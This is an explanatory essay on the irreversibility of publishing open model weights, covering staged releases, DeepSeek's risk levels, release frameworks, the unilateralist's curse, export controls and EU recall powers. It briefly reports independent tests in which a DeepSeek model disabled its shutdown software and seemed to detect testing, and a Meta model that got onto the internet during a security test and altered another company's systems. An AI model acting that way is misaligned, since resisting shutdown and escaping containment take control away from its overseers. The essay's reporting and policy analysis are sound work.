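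OpenAI used a different kind of staged release for GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue text for several coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the smallest of four versions immediately and the other three over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version published | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
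|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys by researchers at Cornell University, one of several outside groups that studied the model during the delay. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it was more willing to publish the largest version because that version's output was only slightly more credible than the previous one's.

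In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion weights, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to reproduce. For the last two and a half months of its staged release, OpenAI was withholding a model when people could already download a similar one.

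It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much, but it did give OpenAI information that the company used in its decision. Each step was irreversible because OpenAI published a complete, smaller model each time. The method also relied on the small versions being a good guide to the large one. They were a good guide to how credible its text would be, but they would be a poor guide to an ability that improves sharply without a change in size, as GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits did. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it offered hosted access and did not release the weights.

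### Chinese developers hold back, 2026

Z.ai followed most of the steps in the first table when it released GLM-5.3, but it did so quickly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai also opened a website for disclosing flaws and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. It claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

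These steps were useful, but two weeks is short compared with the 90 days that software makers often get to fix a single flaw. Z.ai had also announced a length of time rather than a condition for release. A delay is a test only if some result would extend it or cancel the release, and a company that has named a date is under pressure to keep it.

Three other Chinese developers went further in the autumn, after their government proposed a ban on exporting some AI hacking tools. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without releasing its weights. This was a change for a company whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Alibaba can still publish the weights later, though it may also have commercial reasons not to.

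Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. The security firm CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

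The effect of such a reduction depends on how the developer makes it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from the training data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no method removes all the risk. If a developer instead trains the finished model to do badly at hacking, someone with the weights may be able to train the ability back in. Even filtering the data leaves the model with the general coding skill that hacking depends on.

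### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, including conditions under which it would not release a model's weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each of these, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it to one of three levels. The table is based on IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and 刘's (2026) *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

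| Level | The model's ability in that field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek compares the risk with its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
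| L3 | At or above the global frontier | All weights stay private unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, which DeepSeek records internally |

Under the L3 rule, the weights stay private unless the people who want to publish them can show a safety margin. If they can't, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The company still says it is committed to open weights.

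DeepSeek assesses open release separately from its own hosted service. As 刘 explains, it tests every model it plans to publish without the filters that protect the service. This is more realistic than testing with the filters on, but an attacker could go further and retrain the weights, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss.

### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and ready for full release, if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have maliciously altered. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. A model that crosses a red line goes into the red zone, and the developer suspends or postpones its release.

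Yellow is the hardest zone for an open-weight developer because the usual precautions against moderate risks, such as identity checks and filters, work only on a hosted model. A yellow model may therefore be acceptable to offer as a hosted service but too dangerous to release for download. Tse and colleagues say that developers should often ask which channel suits a model as well as whether to release it, and they cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai co-developed the framework, so the example is partly a company's favourable account of its own release.

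The framework also covers a model that looked green when its developer published it but later turns out to be red. Since nobody can reverse the release, Tse and colleagues say the response has to come from the "ecosystem" around the model. Download sites can check users' identities and watch for altered copies. Developers can share warnings, and the provider of a similar hosted model can look for patterns of abuse that may also occur with the downloaded one. Likely targets can strengthen their defences.

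Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that people discovered only after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material. A host eventually took the model down, but copies still circulate widely.

Hosting sites also have limits, because people who upload an altered version often drop the original's restrictions on use. Such measures may reduce casual misuse, but they can't restore the controls the developer gave up. A developer that classifies a model as green is making a prediction about every later version, and it cannot later move the model back to yellow.

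### Who judges

At DeepSeek, an AI ethics committee supervises the policy and must approve the release of weights at L2 or above. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. A committee drawn from several departments may notice problems that a product team would miss. But all its members work for a company that benefits from the release, and outsiders can't check a safety margin that exists only in an internal record. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

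DeepSeek's earlier record gives some grounds for that doubt. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that in December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments to look for severe dangers in their models and be open about the models' abilities and limits. A year later DeepSeek published the weights of V3.2, and Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have tested the model and kept the results private. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but objected that a developer that skips the tests won't know when a model is strong enough to be dangerous.

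DeepSeek was not unusual in this. 世界新聞網's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*, based on a Reuters story, reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers had published model-specific safety results for 31 of them. They had done so by the time of release for only nine, and results published later could not have influenced the decision to publish the weights.

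DeepSeek has since become more open. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), it commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro-0813 model from Concordia AI, which wrote the November framework with Z.ai. Concordia published the results on 25 November. If 0813 refers to a release on 13 August, the assessment came out about 15 weeks after the model. DeepSeek has also promised to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release.

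Outsiders can also test a model without the developer's help, but usually only after its launch. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 that Fangcun AI ran in October 2026 through the public interface, with no funding or special access from DeepSeek. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when testers told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. Such findings can help improve the next model, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish this one.

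Toh and Jain compare three options for who should decide how widely people can access a model. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to use crude thresholds. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would check developers' claims against published criteria. Toh and Jain would also provisionally treat a model more strictly if its safeguards were found to be removable, until the developer supplied better evidence. This rule would apply to almost every current open-weight model, which may be why few developers propose it.

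### What evidence would stop a release

A written condition restrains a company only if some result would clearly breach it. DeepSeek's levels depend on comparisons between models, which can change with the test, so a committee that can choose the test after seeing the scores can also choose the level. According to Z.ai's figures, as reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, which would put it at L3 if those were the frontier models used for comparison. It scored lower than both at building exploits, which would put it at L2.

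The November framework leaves even more to judgement. Tse and colleagues consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. They recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four rather than a separate test for each. This makes sense because the same model is more dangerous where hospitals haven't updated their computers. But two honest reviewers could reach different conclusions, and a reviewer who wants to release the model can be optimistic about society's defences.

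Developers could reduce this freedom by deciding on the tests before they run them. For example, they could state that they will withhold the weights if an outside team retrains the model for a month and then gets it to build a complete exploit for an up-to-date browser. Such a rule would be crude and might stop some harmless releases, but everyone would know whether the model had failed.

### When a rival's release lowers the bar

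The strongest open-weight model marks the boundary between DeepSeek's L1 and L2, so another company can move that boundary by publishing a stronger model. Suppose the policy had applied in August 2026 and GLM-5.2's 77.2% had been the best open score at finding known flaws. A DeepSeek model that scored 80% would have been at L2 and needed the committee's approval. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5%, the DeepSeek model would have dropped to L1 without becoming any less capable.

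The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. When an American company launches a stronger hosted model, the frontier rises, and a model that DeepSeek would have had to keep private may now have to meet only the L2 conditions. If the launch goes badly, the American company can withdraw its model, but DeepSeek can't take back weights it has published in the meantime.

There is a reasonable case for moving boundaries, since withholding a model protects few people if anyone can download a better one. DeepSeek also has red lines that need not move with the competition, as it says it won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A rival's release may then lead to a lighter review without changing what counts as too dangerous. But a lighter review makes DeepSeek less likely to notice that a model has crossed a red line.

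Tse and colleagues likewise base the amount of scrutiny on how far a model lags behind the best closed models. Models well below the frontier need only simplified tests and industry self-regulation. If the frontier keeps advancing, a model that qualifies for this treatment in 2028 could be more capable than any model of 2026. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

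A fixed limit, such as the browser test, would stay the same when a rival published a model. A company that kept to the limit might have to withhold a model while competitors gained users with similar ones, and would face growing pressure to rewrite the rule. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that, after minimal testing, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

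## Many possible releasers and the reach of the law

When several companies hold similar models, the least cautious one decides for everyone whether the weights become public. The others may be right that the model is too dangerous to release, but their restraint helps only until one company decides otherwise. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013; revised journal version 2016). An EA Forum entry (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one example of it.

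The curse does not depend on greed or malice. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants what is best for the world, and that people simply make mistakes about what that is. Suppose *n* developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is

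1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10%, the chance of at least one error is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. To keep it at 10% for the whole group, five developers would each have to lower their error rate to about 2.1%, and twenty to about 0.5%. Care that is enough for a lone developer therefore becomes inadequate as others catch up.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer that finds it is the only one who wants to publish also has reason to doubt its own estimate.

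Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements were identical, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were. But companies gain customers and influence from a release, which probably makes each more likely to judge its own model safe.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this. Group members can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. Each member can lower their estimate to allow for being unusually optimistic, even without talking to the others. Or they can keep their opinions and agree to follow a rule, such as a majority vote.

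The table compares three rules for five developers who make mistakes independently. In the second column the model is harmful, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. In the last two columns the model is beneficial, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it in one and a 60% chance in the other.

| Who must approve a release | Harmful model gets out | Beneficial model stays private (10% error) | Beneficial model stays private (60% error) |
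|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 0.001% | 8% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 68% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 99% |

When developers usually judge well, a majority vote nearly removes the risk of a harmful release and blocks few beneficial ones. But if most of them wrongly fear a beneficial model, the vote will usually keep it private, whereas a single dissenter free to act alone would probably have published it. Requiring everyone's consent reverses the curse, because one mistaken member can then block a good release.

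Bostrom and his co-authors concede in the original paper that it is not at all clear from history that the principle would have done more good than harm, as the critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. Many changes that people now value began with someone who ignored the majority. Phil Zimmermann's release of PGP is arguably an example.

A group that wrongly withholds a model can vote again in six months, but a mistaken release can't be undone. This favours deferring to the group, provided that it does reconsider and that the delay doesn't itself cause lasting harm, such as a concentration of power. A decision to withhold should therefore probably expire after a set time unless the group renews it.

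Deference is also hard to arrange. Developers would have to tell competitors what their unreleased models can do, and agreeing with them to keep products off the market could break competition law. Such an agreement may also collapse if one member refuses, as Szilard's attempt to keep fission research out of the journals did in 1939.

### Tests and licences before release

A law can bind developers that would not defer voluntarily, but only within its jurisdiction. Suppose mandatory testing halved each developer's chance of wrongly judging the harmful model safe, from 10% to 5%. If all five developers had to test, the chance of a release would fall from 41% to 23%. If two of them were in countries without the rule, the chance would fall only to 31%.

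The European Union already imposes binding duties of this kind. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need the EU's permission to publish. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold.

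The United States has fewer binding laws. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for companies to work with the government before they deploy frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

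The federal review apparently leaves out open-weight models, an omission MacCarthy (2026) complained about in August in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly. His case is stronger because a company can't withdraw weights once it has published them, whereas it can still withdraw the hosted models that the government reviews.

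Congress could go further and require a licence to publish the most capable models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court applied such protections to film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), ruling that a censor had to decide quickly and, to stop a film, go to court and prove its case. A similar rule for weights would prevent officials from holding up a harmless model indefinitely. It would also limit how long they could delay a release just to learn more about the model, which is when waiting has the greatest quasi-option value.

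### Export rules stop at publication

Export law can also apply before a release, because putting a file online gives it to people abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first US export control specifically on model weights. The department exempted published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks at the time.

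The department also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to seek them out. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

China proposed something similar on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin. It would ban exports of a few of them outright, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting the weights of leading models would require a licence.

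| | US rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that need an export licence | Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with at least 2 trillion weights, or in the world's top ten for certain capabilities |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Status | Rescission announced in May 2025 | Comments were due by 15 November, and exporters have had to register since 16 October |

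No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, but four, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion weights. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* in The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, so more will probably follow. Smaller models could still need a licence if they ranked in the top ten, but the draft doesn't specify which ranking counts.

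Both governments treated export control as ending at publication. This is realistic, but it gives developers a reason to publish sooner. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese company could avoid the licence by publishing a large model before the rule becomes final. The rule could therefore briefly speed up the release of the advanced weights it is meant to control. According to Akin, the exemption for public technology covers even the AI technologies on the banned list.

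It is less clear whether a developer could still publish a model after the rule took effect. The commerce ministry has suggested that open-source technology might qualify for automatic authorisation. The registration form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open releases. If authorisation is automatic, the rule will prevent few releases, but if officials can refuse it, they will be able to stop a release while only one company has the weights.

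On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. By then the proposal had already affected releases. Ding and Anderson link it to Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest Qwen weights and to other developers reducing their models' hacking ability. The draft also gives companies a reason to offer hosted access rather than release weights, because foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or online interface without an export licence.

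### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Even after weights are public, governments can pressure the companies that store or run them. MacCarthy wants the US to ban any model that fails its safety review, and he argues that sites like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft could enforce the ban because they are subject to American law. He acknowledges the objection that only bad actors would then have the model, but replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

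A ban on a dangerous model would be more like a ban on illegal images than a ban on guns. Seizing a gun takes it out of circulation, but the files on a seized hard drive can still be copied from elsewhere. Even so, bans on illegal images keep them off the sites that most people use. A ban on a dangerous model could do the same, and it would probably stop many opportunists.

But MacCarthy goes too far when he says that bad actors would have to get the weights from such a platform or run them on a big cloud company's servers. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, and a criminal group that owns a few chips doesn't need a cloud provider. A ban would also take the model away from law-abiding defenders. That loss is small if they have an equally good hosted model, but Hugging Face's staff did not find one that would help them in July 2026.

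A hosting site can do more if it acts early. If it refuses to list a highly capable model until the developer supplies test results, the file may never spread, unless the developer releases it another way.

Washington could also punish the developer with sanctions. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away, selling related products and profiting from users' dependence. Sanctions could hurt those sales, and the prospect of losing them might make a developer more careful with its next model. Sanctions would not disable weights already on a user's machine, though a business that depended on the developer's support might stop using the model.

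### What recall can achieve

The US government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model, as it showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

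The letter rests on the legal theory that giving someone access to a model is an export, which Mondaq calls novel. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter could have stopped its own service and any further uploads, but not the copies already in use. Foreign buyers noticed this difference. President Macron of France warned American leaders that turning off "the switch" overnight would hurt their own AI companies, and the National Law Review lists the lack of an American off switch as one attraction of Chinese models. A government that withdraws hosted models too readily may push customers towards models that are beyond anyone's power to recall.

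Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

The Act defines withdrawal, for AI systems, as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A developer that has published weights can delete its download page, close its own service and ask the main hosts to remove their copies. As with earlier takedowns, this would help most if few people had the file yet.

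Recall means getting the system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can recall a hosted model in an afternoon. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can only publish a notice asking them to delete their copies, because it doesn't know who they are and can't disable the files. The definition also refers only to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

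Modified versions are another gap in the law. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes far less. An order to the original developer may therefore leave modified versions online, with no one else clearly responsible for them as a provider.

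European authorities can still act against a company that sells a product built on the model. That would remove the model from many hospitals and banks, which are among the users least likely to misuse it. In Brussels in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues judged that existing governance was not equipped for the risks of weights that nobody can recall. The Commission's power to fine a developer that skips the required tests may be more useful than recall, because it gives the developer a reason to look for dangers before publishing the weights.

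### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others responded with an open letter on 24 July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first, as The Next Web reported in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google signed later, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's text.

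The signatories accept that a release is irreversible, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer’s control" and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they deny that this justifies a prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since thieves can steal a closed model and its developer can overlook its faults.

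Defenders' needs are a serious reason not to ban all open models. The letter is weaker on timing. Its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a sensible standard for a product that a company can recall. With published weights, harm may be demonstrated only after copies have spread, so the protections would apply to the next model. Many signatories also sell chips, cloud services or software for running open models.

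Anthropic did not sign the letter. It published a response three days later, according to *Open letters about AI development*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In the response, Dario Amodei also writes that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", and he counts this among the reasons why open models may be riskier than closed ones. Yet he opposes banning American businesses from using open models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping an attacker.

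Amodei instead calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to determine whether a particular open model is more dangerous. He also says that developers may find ways to make open weights safer, such as the removable modules that AE Studio and Anthropic have studied. Because release is irreversible, testing beforehand makes more sense than waiting for demonstrated harm.

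He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but MacCarthy proposes a ban. That proposal depends on a different view of irreversibility. MacCarthy accepts that people can strip the safeguards from published weights, sometimes within minutes, but he doesn't accept that the weights are then beyond the reach of the law. Amodei's objection to a ban on use applies only partly to MacCarthy's ban, which would also cover the hosts that supply models to opportunists.

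The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that neither open nor closed models are inherently better, and that the greater danger at present is a government that restricts innovation and liberty by favouring one kind. This is a fair objection to rules that treat every open model as dangerous, but it doesn't answer a narrower proposal to test the most capable ones. Cato doesn't discuss whether anyone can recall weights. If an open and a closed model are both judged safe at launch and that judgement proves wrong, only the closed model's developer can withdraw it. A legislature can at least repeal a bad restriction, though American developers might not win back customers they had lost in the meantime.

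Writers in Lawfare have focused on what the law can still do. Khawam, who favours export controls at the right chokepoints, accepts that developers lose control once they publish. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Both questions were still open when the article appeared in November.

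Mandatory testing is similarly limited in reach. Amodei says it would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part, and he thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. MacCarthy suggests the US could gain leverage by making safety rules a condition of access to its market. That would put more pressure on a developer like Z.ai, which also sells its models through American cloud services, than on one that only wants to give its weights away.
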